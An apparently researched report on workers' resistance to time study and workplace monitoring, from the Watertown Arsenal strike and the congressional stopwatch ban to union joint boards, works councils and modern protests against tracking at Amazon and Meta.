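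Together, the strikes did more than most of them could have done alone. The Trades Union Congress, Britain's national union body, told its members to fight the system and to try to modify it where they could not defeat it. Bedaux responded by raising the worker's share of the bonus. His company also renamed its units, changing the B to the "allowed minute" or the "point". The renaming did not change the work, but it shows that the company thought its reputation was losing it business, though British firms continued to hire it.

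Nelson also reports a resurgence of strikes and union protests in the United States, though he gives no count. In the 1930s workers often listed the Bedaux plan, which they called "Be-do," among their grievances, and unions attacked industrial engineers with no connection to Bedaux. The protests that led car and tyre makers to cut back time study were part of this unrest.

Large firms also created or strengthened personnel departments, whose managers had a professional interest in keeping the shop floor calm and resisted changes that might cause unrest. Engineers increasingly had to keep to work that did not directly affect wages or conditions. This was a "narrowed" outcome that employers enforced on their own staff. Shop-floor protest contributed to it, but so did the growth of unions and the start of federal regulation of labour relations. The change reached only a small percentage of plants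 before the Second World War.

### Workarounds in warehouses and gig work

Amazon's warehouse workers have a modern version of restriction. Cheon and Erickson report that workers call their methods of dealing with the company's tracking system "tricks", and group these by how far workers go along with the system. Some workers take part actively but bend the system to their own ends, some comply passively, and some refuse.

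Workers who game a system can end up helping their employer. Cheon and Erickson draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where machine operators made a game of beating their quotas. Winning relieved the boredom and gave them a sense of control, but it also made them work faster. So a forecaster who hears that workers are gaming a system cannot assume that output is falling.

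Cheon and Erickson also review studies of gig work, in which people take jobs through an app. Freelancers on the website Upwork learn how its algorithm behaves and then avoid or manipulate it, and some use other websites to escape its control. Food couriers choose their tasks, hours and vehicles to suit the software, and learn how from other couriers. People earn more or keep some control over their day this way, but there is little sign that these methods have made a company remove its software.

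This kind of resistance is harder than it was in 1928. Taylor's observer timed a few people for a short period, and they could slow down while he watched. A warehouse scanner records the whole shift, so a worker who slows down to keep the standard from rising risks discipline for working slowly. Even so, software records only what its designers thought to measure, and it depends on people to correct its mistakes.

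Collective protest can win more, but Minotakis and Faras observe that platform companies refuse to disclose their algorithms even when workers' struggles force other concessions. Workers may therefore win better terms without being able to check whether the company has changed how it rates them or assigns their work.

### Protest over tracking at Meta

The protest at Meta shows how much employees can win without a union contract. Besides the half-hour pauses, Meta let staff request a full exemption from the tracking, according to an internal memo described in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. The company therefore narrowed the programme slightly but kept control over who could leave it.

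The effect of the protest is hard to isolate because a leak halted the programme. Stan (2026) reported the leak the next day in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*. Fadilpašić (2026) noted in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* that nobody knew how long the pause would last. A company can usually repair a security fault and carry on, so the protest may help to explain why Meta had not resumed the tracking by September.

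Refusing alone is riskier than refusing as a group. The New Jersey worker who objected to webcam photographs alleges that her employer fired her, whereas Meta made a concession in response to more than 1,500 signatures. Workers can also resist without refusing. An employer that records people to train AI needs them to work normally, but the survey experiment described earlier suggests that some would evade the monitoring.

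### Employers who monitor organisers

Employers can also use monitoring to weaken resistance before it begins. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, studied union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University through 142 documents, including legal filings, news reports and organisers' accounts. Amazon ranked stores in its Whole Foods grocery chain on a "heat map" by their risk of unionising, using data that included staff turnover, calls to human resources and recorded safety violations. A company can use such a map to send anti-union consultants to a store, or temporarily improve conditions there, before anyone has started to organise.

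Reiber and colleagues also describe employers who watched private Facebook groups and used scheduling software to move union supporters to other shops. Some organisers at Amazon said managers had kept them at isolated workstations. The company sent anti-union messages through the phone app workers needed for their jobs.

These cases cannot show how common such practices are, because the researchers chose campaigns in which technology had played a known part. The researchers also support unions, and the lead researcher helped to organise at Boston University. They deliberately left out employers' statements. Monitoring did not always defeat union campaigns. Workers at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse voted for a union in 2022, though they still had no contract when the researchers wrote. Workers at Bessemer, Alabama, voted against a union twice.

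Joseph & Feiss used similar methods without computers. The firm screened out likely militants during hiring, and at lunch it seated workers at tables where an appointed head monitored the conversation and forbade foreign languages. A union tried to organise the plant between 1922 and 1925 and failed, though steady work and good welfare provision also worked against the union. Software makes this kind of monitoring cheaper and lets an employer use it at many sites at once.

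A forecaster therefore has to treat the cost of conflict, *c*, as something the employer can change. An employer may want a monitoring system that barely raises output because it makes later resistance less likely. A lack of open conflict after a firm installs such a system is weak evidence that workers have accepted it.

### What gave resisters leverage

Scarce skills protect workers only if the employer can't find substitutes during the dispute. The pressers at Joseph & Feiss were skilled, but the company found enough replacements to defeat them. Software can now make substitutes easier to find. Amazon rerouted orders away from striking workers and used its gig-work app, Amazon Flex, to replace some of them.

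**Knowledge that managers lacked** gave workers more protection. The machinists who held out against Taylor at Midvale knew far more about the work than he did. But this advantage shrinks once the employer has recorded the knowledge. During a strike at Boston University, the university had much of the strikers' course material in its online teaching system, which made their work easier to cover. Workers, including those whose keystrokes might train their replacements, therefore have the most leverage before their employer installs a recording system.

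Tight labour markets make it more expensive for employers to lose workers. When labour was scarce during the First World War, Taylor's followers added training, benefits and other personnel work to their system. After the recession of 1920–21, cost-conscious employers turned increasingly to consultants who used time study aggressively. In Blanc's *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (2026), JS Tan, who organises technology workers, describes a similar reversal. Before 2022, he says, companies offered perks and discretion because dissatisfied employees could leave for another job. After interest rates rose, companies cut jobs and took a harder line with staff. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) identifies AI as another major reason that workers' leverage has shrunk.

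Solidarity can make up for a weak labour market. Workers struck against Bedaux and protested in the car and tyre plants during the Depression, when most strikers would have struggled to find another job. Technology workers may now be in a similar position. Silicon Valley's white-collar staff have mostly stayed out of unions, but KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that AI and immigration enforcement have given them new reasons to join. If many join, conflict could cost firms such as Meta more, even as each employee becomes easier to replace.

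## The stopwatch ban in United States government arsenals

Workers at the army's arsenals, which made weapons and equipment, could take their objections to the stopwatch to Congress because it paid for the plants. Workers in private factories had to change their employer's mind or make the practice too costly to keep. After a strike of about a week at the Watertown Arsenal in 1911, arsenal workers and their unions pressed Congress for more than three years. In 1915 Congress forbade the army and navy to spend money on time study or bonuses, and the army's ban appears to have lasted until 1947.

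### The strike in the Watertown foundry

Carl Barth began work at Watertown, near Boston, on 14 June 1909. General William Crozier, who ran the army's weapons production as Chief of Ordnance, supported Taylor's system. In December 1910, five months before Watertown offered any worker a bonus, he brought together the commanding officers of the main manufacturing arsenals. They studied the new methods and recommended them for other plants.

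Crozier thought the workers valued their government jobs too much to strike. They had an eight-hour day, seven full holidays, thirteen half-holidays and thirteen days of paid absence a year, according to Westlander's 2020 essay *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar*, which relies largely on Robert Kanigel's biography of Taylor.

The first organised opposition came from the Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois. When the army prepared to introduce the system there in the spring of 1911, employees attacked it with the help of Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, and James O'Connell, president of the machinists' union. They secured hearings before the House of Representatives' labour committee, and O'Connell sent a circular that Drury calls alarmist. Stevens Archives' *Box 108*, a catalogue of papers on the dispute, lists testimony to the committee dated 28 April,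 so the unions had reached Congress before the Watertown strike.

At Watertown, Dwight Merrick, a time-study expert trained by Taylor, had timed jobs in the machine shop without protest. That summer he moved to the foundry and timed a moulder named Hendry, who had twenty years' experience. Merrick decided the job could be done in 24 minutes but allowed 40. Hendry complained that 40 was too little, and a manager raised the allowance to 50, the time Hendry had taken before Merrick arrived. By then a workmate had secretly timed Hendry and concluded he needed 44 minutes.

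Twenty-four moulders wrote to the commanding officer that the stopwatch was humiliating and "un-American in principle". The next day, another experienced moulder refused to let Merrick time his work, and the two quarrelled. The arsenal dismissed the man, and the other moulders walked out with him. Guards escorted the strike committee to the commander's office, and managers had the strikers' clothes and belongings thrown into the yard in boxes. The men went back to work after about a week.

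Crozier suspected that the Rock Island campaign had encouraged the strikers, while Taylor blamed the strike on poor preparation. Westlander gives more weight to grievances within the foundry, since the strikers had not notified their union in Boston. National leaders are therefore unlikely to have organised the walkout, though the men could still have read O'Connell's circular.

The union then made the strike a national matter. Boston newspapers reported it prominently, the editor of the moulders' union journal visited the arsenal, and the union alerted its members of Congress. On 21 August the House authorised a special committee to investigate Taylor's system and others like it.

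### What the House committee heard and concluded

The committee's members were William B. Wilson, William Redfield and John Tilson. Wilson, the chairman, had been a coal miner and risen through his union before entering Congress. The members spent three days at Watertown and held hearings in Boston, New York and Washington between 4 October 1911 and 12 February 1912. Before the committee reached its conclusions, Taylor wrote confidently that the hearings had "tamed" the labour leaders who testified.

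Taylor told the committee in January 1912 that time study, bonus systems and other devices were only tools of scientific management. The system itself, he said, required a "complete mental revolution" in which workers and managers stopped arguing over how to divide the gains and concentrated on increasing them. Wilson asked how workers could protect themselves against management. Taylor replied that they could refuse to work at the set pace, and added that under his system the two sides were the best of friends. Wilson objected that managers held the power, so any say the workers had would depend on the managers.

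Taylor was also vague about the allowance for interruptions and delays. When asked how he calculated it, he answered, "Through a very careful study". The Hoxie inquiry's later findings on time study undermined that answer. Taylor's distinction between the system and its tools may also have weakened his case against a ban, because by his own account Congress could prohibit the stopwatch without abolishing scientific management.

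According to Drury, the committee cautiously approved some features of the system and condemned others. The hearings gave the unions a public record of workers' objections and an official body that took those objections seriously, but Congress did not pass a ban for another three years.

The unions also lobbied the War Department. *Management of Arsenals*, a newspaper report from January 1912 or 1913, describes delegates from arsenals across the country complaining to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, about "speeding up". Stimson assured them that the department did not intend to speed up its employees. The men seemed satisfied but arranged to return the following week. His promise offered limited protection, since he left office in March 1913 and his successor could have taken a different view.

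On 17 June 1913 most of Watertown's employees petitioned the government to abandon the stopwatch system, and their union representatives filed a second petition four days later. Crozier answered at length in September. Drury believed the petitions misrepresented the employees' feelings, and the participation figures also give some reason for doubt. Only 210 of about 600 employees had spent any time on bonus jobs the month before, so at least 90 of the people behind the first petition had no current experience of the bonus. They may have feared that their turn was coming, or signed out of loyalty to the union or their workmates. This matters for forecasting because a political campaign can draw on many more people than the practice has yet affected.

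### The premium formula

The arsenal first timed a job with a stopwatch and then added two-thirds. A worker who finished within this allowance received the ordinary day rate for the time spent on the job, plus pay for half of the time saved. Anyone who took longer still received the full day rate. If *A* is the time allowed and *t* the time taken, and *t* is less than *A*, then:

hourly pay = day rate × ½ × (1 + *A*/*t*)

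For a job measured at 30 minutes, *A* is 50 minutes:

| Time taken | Time saved | Premium, in minutes of pay | Hourly pay above day rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 minutes | none | none | none |
| 50 minutes | none | none | none |
| 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 | 12.5% |
| 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 | 33.3% |
| 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 12.5 | 50% |

The worker who takes 30 minutes is paid for 40, a third more than the day rate. The same rule produced Hendry's allowance, since 24 minutes plus two-thirds of that is 40. If his workmate was right that he needed 44 minutes, he would have earned no premium under the first allowance and about 7 per cent above his day rate under the revised allowance of 50 minutes.

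The Watertown plan was milder than Taylor's own. Taylor's workers lost their whole bonus if they missed the set time, whereas Watertown's premium shrank gradually as a job took longer. Crozier reported that by September 1913 the arsenal had dismissed nobody for failing to earn a bonus. But foremen also received bonuses based on their workers' performance, which gave them a reason to push for faster work.

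### The army's results

Crozier reported that the new methods saved Watertown $49,000 in the year to June 1912. He thought the saving would have been $100,000 if the arsenal had used them all year as widely as it did in May and June. The arsenal also reduced its stores by $122,000. On about sixty jobs that workers had done under both payment systems, output per worker was about two and a half times as high under the premium system.

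Workers earned more too. In May 1913 machinists earned an average of 24 per cent above the day rate while on premium jobs, and fewer than 4 per cent of them received no premium. The averages in other departments were at least as high. The most common five-point band among machinists was 30 to 35 per cent extra. By the formula, machinists in that band finished jobs in almost exactly the stopwatch time, between 4 per cent slower and 2 per cent faster. Either they worked very steadily or Merrick's times for machine work were less demanding than those he set in the foundry.

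The army's figures are roughly consistent with each other. It paid $22,000 in premiums in the seventeen months to May 1913. If premiums averaged 24 per cent of ordinary wages throughout, the ordinary wages for that work came to about $92,000. At the old rate of output, the wages would have been two and a half times as much, or $229,000. The army paid about $114,000 including premiums, which implies a saving of about $81,000 a year. This lies between Crozier's two figures, although the periods differ and the calculation leaves out the cost of the experts and new equipment.

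This consistency doesn't show that the stopwatch caused the savings. All the figures came from Crozier, who was defending his own policy. Barth had spent two years improving machinery and organisation before the first bonus, and, as at Link-Belt, some of the gain may have come from faster cutting steel. The army could reduce its stores without timing workers. A ban on the stopwatch and the bonus would therefore cost the army less than the full reported savings.

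### The riders of 1915

Members of both houses had introduced bills against the stopwatch, but the ban passed as riders, conditions attached to spending bills. *Box 108* lists a debate on the "Dietrick Amendment" in the Congressional Record of 23 February 1915. On 3 March the House forced the Senate to accept provisions in the army and navy spending bills that barred using the money for time study with a stopwatch or for bonuses.

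Riders gave the House an advantage because the Senate could not reject one without risking a delay to military spending. They were also easy to enforce, because a manager who used a stopwatch risked his own salary. The army's version, as the U.S. Congress (1946) still worded it three decades later, stopped the pay of any officer, foreman or other person in charge of a government employee while that person was making a time study of the employee's work.

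The 1915 riders took effect on 1 July, but the War Department had already started removing the system. In March 1915, Drury expected the ban to last "for a year, at least".

### When the ban ended

A rider normally expires with the spending law that contains it, so Congress had to renew the ban every year. The ban was still an issue in 1945, when the federal Budget Bureau produced a six-page paper, *Legislative restrictions on time studies in Federal Government*. The army spending act of 16 July 1946, which covered the year to 30 June 1947, contained the ban in full.

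Accounts of the ban usually say that it ended in 1949, but the statutes suggest that the army's ban lapsed in mid-1947, after 32 years. The ban had appeared among the general provisions the year before, but it is missing from those of the act passed on 30 July 1947 (U.S. Congress, 1947) and of the army act passed the following June (U.S. Congress, 1948).

The navy's ban lasted longer. U.S. Congress's *Department of the Navy Appropriation Act, 1949* (1948) still barred contracts with outside firms or individuals to time navy employees, as well as bonuses for anything except useful suggestions. The act ran until 30 June 1949. Its wording was narrower than the army's because it covered hiring someone to make a time study but did not mention navy supervisors who made one.

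In May 1949, five weeks before that act expired, Representative John Fogarty of Rhode Island introduced a bill to make the navy's restrictions permanent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 4839* (1949) repeated them almost word for word and went to the Armed Services Committee. If the ban ended in 1949, the date usually given, then Congress left it out of the next military spending law, U.S. Congress' *National Military Establishment Appropriation Act of 1950* (1949), enacted that October.

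It is unclear why the ban ended. Republicans took control of Congress in January 1947 and passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted unions, a month before the army's ban disappeared. A less union-friendly majority could plausibly explain the army's change. But the same Congress kept the navy's ban in 1948, and Democrats had regained control by the time that ban expired. Lobbying by army managers could also explain the difference between the two services. The acts do not state a reason and contain no evidence that competition from more efficient producers forced the change.

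The statutes do show how easily a rider can disappear. Congress could end the ban by leaving out one paragraph, so nobody had to win a vote to repeal it. Under Fogarty's bill, opponents would have needed a new law to remove the restrictions.

### Why Congress could stop the army

Congress controlled the arsenals' funding, so it could ban the stopwatch there by refusing to pay for its use. To ban it in private factories, Congress would have had to regulate thousands of firms and defend its power to do so in court. Crozier could argue for the system, but he could not run it without money from Congress. State ownership alone did not guarantee a ban, since French arsenals took up Taylor's methods during the First World War while the American ban stayed in place.

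**The workers had political allies.** Arsenal employees could vote for the people who set their employer's budget, and they belonged to national unions that could lobby in Washington. A few hundred Watertown workers had little electoral influence by themselves, but the unions had reason to treat the arsenals as a test case, because official approval of the system there would have made it harder to oppose in private industry. Even if Crozier's higher estimate was right, giving up the whole system at Watertown would have cost taxpayers $100,000 a year, too little for most of them to notice.

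**Competition put little pressure on the arsenals.** By Crozier's figures, the premium system raised output two and a half times and pay by about a quarter, which roughly halved the labour cost of a job. With labour at 30 per cent of total cost, this gives the 15 per cent cost advantage that doubles a private firm's relative market share in under three years on the earlier assumptions. But the arsenals' main customer was the government that owned them, so higher costs led to a larger budget request rather than lost sales.

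Private contractors could still take some of the work, but Congress limited that threat too. The section of the navy's 1948 act that banned the stopwatch also barred the navy from buying ships or equipment from private firms if a government yard could produce them without an "appreciable increase in cost", with an exception for national defence. Fogarty's bill combined the same measures. Together they protected navy workers from the stopwatch and from losing their jobs to firms that used it, but only while government yards' costs stayed reasonably close to those of private firms.

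### What the ban did not reach

The riders did not apply to private industry, which employed nearly all American factory workers. Bedaux and other consultants built their businesses while the ban was in force. A private company could use time study even when making goods for the army, because the 1946 wording covered only employees of the United States government. Each rider also restricted only the money in its own act, so it did not protect employees paid through other laws.

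The ban left most of Taylor's system alone. Managers could still plan work centrally, improve machines, standardise tools and keep detailed cost records. They could also pay for workers' suggestions, and the 1946 act explicitly allowed cash rewards for ideas that improved production, as Taylor had recommended. The outcome was "narrowed" while the ban lasted. If army managers brought back the stopwatch after 1947, the longer-term outcome was "delayed", but the end of the ban does not prove that they did.

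This case disproves the claim that an efficient practice always overcomes objections. The army wanted the system, reported large savings from it and already had it running, yet Congress removed the two parts that workers disliked most and kept them out through two world wars. The savings may have been exaggerated, but the army's own managers believed in them.

The ban is much weaker evidence of what will happen when firms compete for customers. Congress could absorb the extra cost because it was both employer and customer, a position that few private companies are in. The closest modern parallel would be a legislature that refused to pay for software to monitor its own civil servants. Forecasts should also count the ban as one victory for resistance, rather than one for each arsenal and navy yard, because a single decision in Congress covered them all.

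## How collective bargaining changed the terms of adoption

Private employers did not depend on Congress for money, so their workers could not get the stopwatch banned as the arsenal workers had. In a few industries, though, unions won a say in how employers used it. These firms kept some of Taylor's methods, while a union or joint board helped set the standards, the pay and the rules for settling disputes. This "bargained" outcome was rare before 1940.

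### What an employer gains from an agreement

An employer has little reason to share control unless workers can make refusing expensive. The adoption condition shows why. In the rows below, labour is again 30 per cent of unit cost.

| Case | Output gain | Pay premium | Conflict cost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers accept the system without resisting | 25% | 10% | none | 3.6% |
| Employer imposes it and workers resist | 15% | 10% | 1% | 0.3% |
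| Employer and union agree terms | 25% | 15% | none | 2.4% |

An employer who faces resistance does much better by agreeing terms with workers than by imposing the system, even though the agreement makes the pay premium half as large again. The premium could rise to almost 24 per cent before imposing the system became the better choice. Any premium between 10 and 24 per cent leaves both sides better off than a fight would. An employer whose workers cannot resist does worse under the same agreement, because its saving falls from 3.6 to 2.4 per cent.

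The employer gains from the agreement only if output rises, so union members also have to stop holding back production. Taylor's followers therefore made this their main condition for working with unions.

### How Taylor's circle and the unions came together

In 1912 Taylor told the House committee that workers who disliked a task could refuse to do it. By 1914 he had a better answer, and Nyland traces the change to a year of contacts between Taylor's circle and the unions. Before the Commission on Industrial Relations began its hearings on Taylor's system, Taylor showed A. J. Portenar of the printers' union around plants he had reorganised. In April, members of what became the Taylor Society, founded by Taylor's closest associates, discussed the unions' hostility as one of their big problems. Morris Cooke, an engineer who had helped Taylor write *The Principles of Scientific Management*,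 told them they had a duty to learn what unions wanted.

Ten days later the Commission asked Taylor who should decide when a manager and a worker honestly disagreed. He suggested an independent tribunal and said he hoped the federal government would one day provide one. The unions' testimony was mostly hostile to his system, but Nyland finds that all but one of the union witnesses showed a new willingness to talk. In September, Samuel Gompers wrote to Robert Hoxie that the great obstacle was employers' refusal to recognise unions. He thought the system might become beneficial if they gave way on that.

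In October Taylor went further and proposed that employers and unions jointly appoint the efficiency expert. He said a sensible company "would be delighted to have the union appoint an expert" and would pay the expert's wages. Robert Valentine, Hoxie's adviser on management, addressed the society's annual meeting that December. In Valentine (1914), *The Functions of the Industrial Counselor*, he said he worked from two assumptions, a belief in scientific management and a belief in "absolute democracy in group action".

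### Whether Taylor himself accepted unions

Historians disagree about whether Taylor would have approved of the alliance that followed. Milton Nadworny, whose 1955 history of scientific management and the unions is the most detailed case against Taylor, argued that Taylor remained implacably opposed to unions and that his offers to work with them were insincere. Nadworny relied on Taylor's private papers, Taylor's last public statement on unions and the Hoxie report. Nyland reexamined the same evidence and rejected this conclusion.

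Taylor's papers show that he opposed compulsory union membership and never accepted that bargaining should settle every question about work. Nyland points out that a person can hold both views and still see a place for unions. He also accuses Nadworny of reading the last statement selectively, and he is right that Nadworny reports the refusal to bargain over everything but omits the offer of a jointly appointed expert.

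Taylor, however, wanted unions to educate their members before his side would cooperate. He also told Hoxie that scientific management could make collective bargaining "unnecessary" as a protection for workers. Nyland gives no example of a plant where Taylor himself shared control with a union, and Taylor died in March 1915, before anyone could hold him to his offers. Nyland's description of Taylor's position as "somewhat ambiguous" fits the evidence better than Nyland's later claim that Taylor and his disciples responded in an "uncompromisingly democratic" way.

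For forecasting, the order of events matters more than Taylor's sincerity. He proposed the tribunal and the joint expert after the Watertown strike and the House investigation, while the unions were still pressing Congress for a ban. Nyland agrees that Taylor paid close attention to the unions' concerns only after the unions and sympathetic reformers forced him to.

### Joint boards in the clothing trades

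The first joint board began work within months of Taylor's October proposal. In 1915 Louis Brandeis was the arbitrator under the Protocols of Peace, an agreement that governed labour relations in New York's garment industry. He persuaded an association of blouse manufacturers and the International Ladies Garment Workers Union to appoint Valentine as the neutral director of a Board of Protocol Standards. The board was to recommend methods that raised efficiency and protected jobs. Valentine lacked the technical knowledge, so he asked Sanford Thompson, who had earlier designed a case for use in timing workers secretly, to oversee the technical work. Thompson now studied production on behalf of both the employers and the union.

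The First World War widened these contacts because the federal government put union officials and Taylor Society members on the same production committees. Rock Island Arsenal, where the campaign against Taylor's system had started in 1911, got joint committees on working conditions, piece rates and production methods. The engineer Otto Beyer set them up while Congress's ban on the stopwatch was in force.

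In Cleveland, the clothing manufacturers and the union jointly controlled a Board of Referees, and Cooke was the final umpire in disputes over production standards. Workers still had to meet a standard, but they could appeal to someone their union had helped choose. Under Taylor's original plan, the planning department made the final decision.

Sidney Hillman's Amalgamated Clothing Workers, the men's clothing union, won the widest powers. According to Nyland, it helped set piece rates, finance weak firms and plan new product lines, influenced the choice of foremen, and negotiated the introduction of new machinery. *The new industrial revolution and wages* credits the union with saving at least two companies from closure, which together employed 4,000 people. This kind of help gave employers a reason to work with the union besides ending conflict.

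Joint control also gave individual workers a way to challenge a judgement about their performance. The Outlook (1921) described the Industrial Court of the clothing industry in Rochester, New York. A cutter who had been off sick found that his employer had no place for him, and he appealed after two weeks. The employer told the court he was incompetent. William Leiserson, who heard the case, refused to consider the charge because nobody had told the man his work was unsatisfactory, and the firm had raised his pay a week before he fell ill. The same rule would help a worker whom software rates as too slow, because the employer could not produce a bad score for the first time at the dismissal hearing.

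Unions could also end these agreements. In April 1920 the silk-ribbon industry signed a contract that covered output and its restriction and combined features of hourly pay and piece work. The union cancelled it, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1923) considered exceptional because similar unions were often striking to win recognition at the time.

### Shop committees on the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad

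The best-known experiment took place in railroad repair shops. *Designing the capital-labour accord* reports that Beyer designed his plan for union-management cooperation in 1918, but that no railroad used it until after the national shop workers' strike of 1922, which the unions lost. Daniel Willard, president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad (B&O), had broken with other employers and signed a contract with the unions. He was looking for savings because competition from rivals such as the Pennsylvania Railroad made it hard to raise rates.

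The plan began in 1923 at the Glenwood shop in Pittsburgh, which had a reputation for inefficiency and poor labour relations. Siegel and Weinberg (1982), in *Labor-Management Cooperation*, describe how it worked:

1. The craft unions and the managers of each shop chose members for a joint committee.
2. The committee met at least once a month to discuss ways of improving the work and the conditions.
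3. A higher committee dealt with proposals that the shops passed up and with questions that affected the whole railroad.
4. Wages and working hours stayed in the ordinary union contract, outside the committees' business.

By 1924 all 45 of the company's shops had committees. The proposals were mostly modest. At one Glenwood meeting in July 1924, the committee went through 33 suggestions in less than two and a half hours, including repairing leaky pipes and installing fixed ladders to make a fan easier to maintain. According to Beyer's figures, quoted in *The stock market crash*, employees had made 21,900 suggestions by the autumn of 1928, and the railroad had adopted 18,551 of them, or 85 per cent. Beyer's staff sorted 326 suggestions by who gained most and found that just over half mainly benefited management.

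Beyer said the plan also brought fewer grievances, lower staff turnover, steadier work and slightly higher pay. He had designed it and worked for the unions, so his account deserves some skepticism. Willard would not pay more than his competitors, which limited what workers could earn from their ideas. The clearest benefit came in 1924 and 1925, when the railroad gave its own shops heavy repair work that it might otherwise have sent to outside firms.

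The outcome at the B&O was "narrowed" as well as "bargained" because the committees dropped a central part of what Taylor's successors were selling. *Designing the capital-labour accord* describes the plan as a break with piece work and a shift in focus to total productivity. Workers supplied the knowledge that Taylor had wanted managers to collect, but the railroad did not use it to set timed tasks and bonuses for individual workers.

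Foremen disliked the committees as much as other foremen had disliked Taylor's planners. At Glenwood in 1924, one supervisor bullied three employee representatives into resigning. On the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway, which tried the plan in one shop, supervisors offered almost no suggestions, and a union official thought the meetings had become more like a burlesque than cooperation.

### How few employers joined

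Three other large American railroads copied the B&O to some degree, as did a handful of firms elsewhere. Cooke concluded that employers would not seriously consider sharing control unless independent unions pressed them. The American Federation of Labor tested this in the southern cotton industry, where unions were weak. It hired Geoffrey Brown, a consultant from the Taylor movement, to explain the benefits of cooperation to mill owners. Between March 1930 and September 1931 he held more than 200 meetings with managers and directors and persuaded three small firms, all in Columbus, Georgia.

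Most employers who wanted to consult their workers preferred to do it without a union. Kaufman (2000) reports that company-run employee representation grew from a scheme at the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company in 1915 to two million or more members, until the Wagner Act of 1935 prohibited labour organisations that employers dominated. Managers could use such a scheme to learn about grievances before they became strikes, which lowers the cost of conflict, but it gave workers no independent power to demand a larger premium.

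Taylor's followers also disagreed about independent unions. Henry Dennison, a former president of the Taylor Society, ran a successful company union in his firm. In December 1928 Cooke told the society that employers who kept their workers out of independent unions might be acting against the public interest, however good the conditions they offered. When the meeting backed Cooke, Dennison stormed out. The next year some of Taylor's closest disciples defended workers who were striking against the Bedaux system, a cheaper version of Taylor's methods, and the society postponed its annual conference in support of the strikers.

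Jacoby (1983), in *Union-Management Cooperation in the United States*, found that cooperation in the 1920s spread only to industries where the market for union-made goods was shrinking, and did not survive the Depression. The Naumkeag Steam Cotton Company in Salem, Massachusetts, followed this pattern. In the late 1920s its labour costs were too high, and its union proposed working together to reduce waste. After a technician studied the jobs for a joint committee, each worker had more machines to tend. The company dismissed or demoted some people and paid the rest more for the extra load.

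The improvement did not last. In 1931 the company asked for wage cuts, which the workers would accept only if it withdrew the heavier workloads. The company refused and cut wages again, and strikes ended the arrangement. The workers had accepted more work in return for more pay, and a joint study of how many machines a person could tend could not keep that exchange fair once prices collapsed.

Cooperation weakened on the B&O too, though it did not end. Siegel and Weinberg put the number of suggestions in the plan's first fifteen years at almost 31,000. Combined with Beyer's figure for 1928, their total implies that suggestions fell from nearly 5,000 a year to fewer than 1,000. Workers had little reason to propose ways of saving labour while the railroad was laying people off, and by 1932 its layoffs were about as severe as its competitors'. In 1931 union members at the St Louis Terminal Railway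 unanimously rejected the same plan, and some called it a "speed up system".

Jacoby concluded that unions and employers cooperate only under intermediate economic stress. Nyland agrees, and stresses that employers who face no serious threat from competitors, unions or government also tend to abandon cooperation. This complicates the claim that competition overrides resistance. Moderate competition from non-union firms led unionised employers and their workers to bargain over efficiency, while severe competition and falling demand destroyed those bargains.

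### The narrower bargaining of the 1940s

Unions grew quickly after 1935, and Frederick Taylor's remaining followers expected joint control to grow with them. In 1940 Cooke and Philip Murray, who would soon lead the union federation the Congress of Industrial Organizations, published a book urging unions to take part in managing industry. The same year, General Motors and the car workers' union appointed George Taylor as umpire under their contract. He had arbitrated disputes in Philadelphia's hosiery industry and was a member of the Taylor Society.

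General Motors took only part of the clothing industry's system. It accepted a formal grievance procedure and an outside umpire but refused to share decisions about production. Small clothing firms had needed the unions' engineers and sometimes their money, but General Motors was the largest corporation in the world and needed neither.

During the Second World War the government encouraged joint committees but protected managers' authority. Siegel and Weinberg report that officials urged about 20,000 defence plants to set up production committees, and about 5,000 did. Those 5,000 plants employed seven million people, roughly 40 per cent of the workforce the government was trying to reach. Perhaps 1,000 of the committees dealt with productivity or saving materials, while many of the rest organised car pools, worked on morale or existed only on paper. Most of the committees disappeared when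 the war ended. The War Labor Board, which settled wartime disputes, insisted that unions must not interfere in hiring, promotion or the general management of a plant.

Unions kept demanding a share in management after 1945, and employers fought them hard. Nyland writes that the government increasingly sided with the employers from 1947, and by 1949 joint control was rare. Under the settlement that replaced it, employers chose the technology and unions bargained over wages, hours and grievances.

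Workers could still win good terms under this settlement when employers feared disruption from new machinery. In 1960 the meatpacker Armour, which was closing six obsolete plants that employed 5,000 people, set up a committee with its two unions and a neutral member to retrain and relocate the workers. The committee had a fund of $500,000, or $100 per worker. Kaiser Steel and the steelworkers' union agreed on a stronger plan in 1963. The company virtually guaranteed workers against losing their jobs, reduced its workforce only as people left, and gave participating employees 32.5 per cent of the savings. The unions did not stop the new technology at either company, but at Kaiser the union changed who paid for the transition and who shared the gain.

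### Works councils

The American experiments depended on an employer's consent. Britain also left the matter to employers and unions. A government committee recommended joint works committees in 1917, and more than 1,000 had appeared by 1923, but many had stopped functioning by 1925.

A German law of February 1920 required workplaces with at least 20 regular employees to have a works council, which all employees over 18 elected by secret ballot. Employers had to give the council quarterly reports on the business and access to wage books. The council could influence dismissals and the introduction of new working methods, and it was also supposed to help raise efficiency. Employers feared for their authority and their commercial secrets, while many radical workers thought the councils far too weak.

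The councils existed throughout the years when German firms were slowly adopting Taylor's methods. This is weak evidence that the councils slowed adoption, because the firms had other reasons to move slowly. It does show that a legal right to a say did not keep the methods out.

Today a German employer needs the works council's agreement before it installs equipment to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. A council can use this power to shape how a technology is used without blocking it, by accepting some of the functions a supplier sells together and refusing others. For example, it might let a haulage firm use location data to assign loads but not to discipline drivers.

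Only a firm's current employees vote for its works council, so agreements that protect them can leave much of the burden of adjustment to people the firm never hires. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) cites research on Germany in which industrial robots displaced manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs offset the loss in total local employment. Fewer young workers entered manufacturing.

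### What current contracts say about AI

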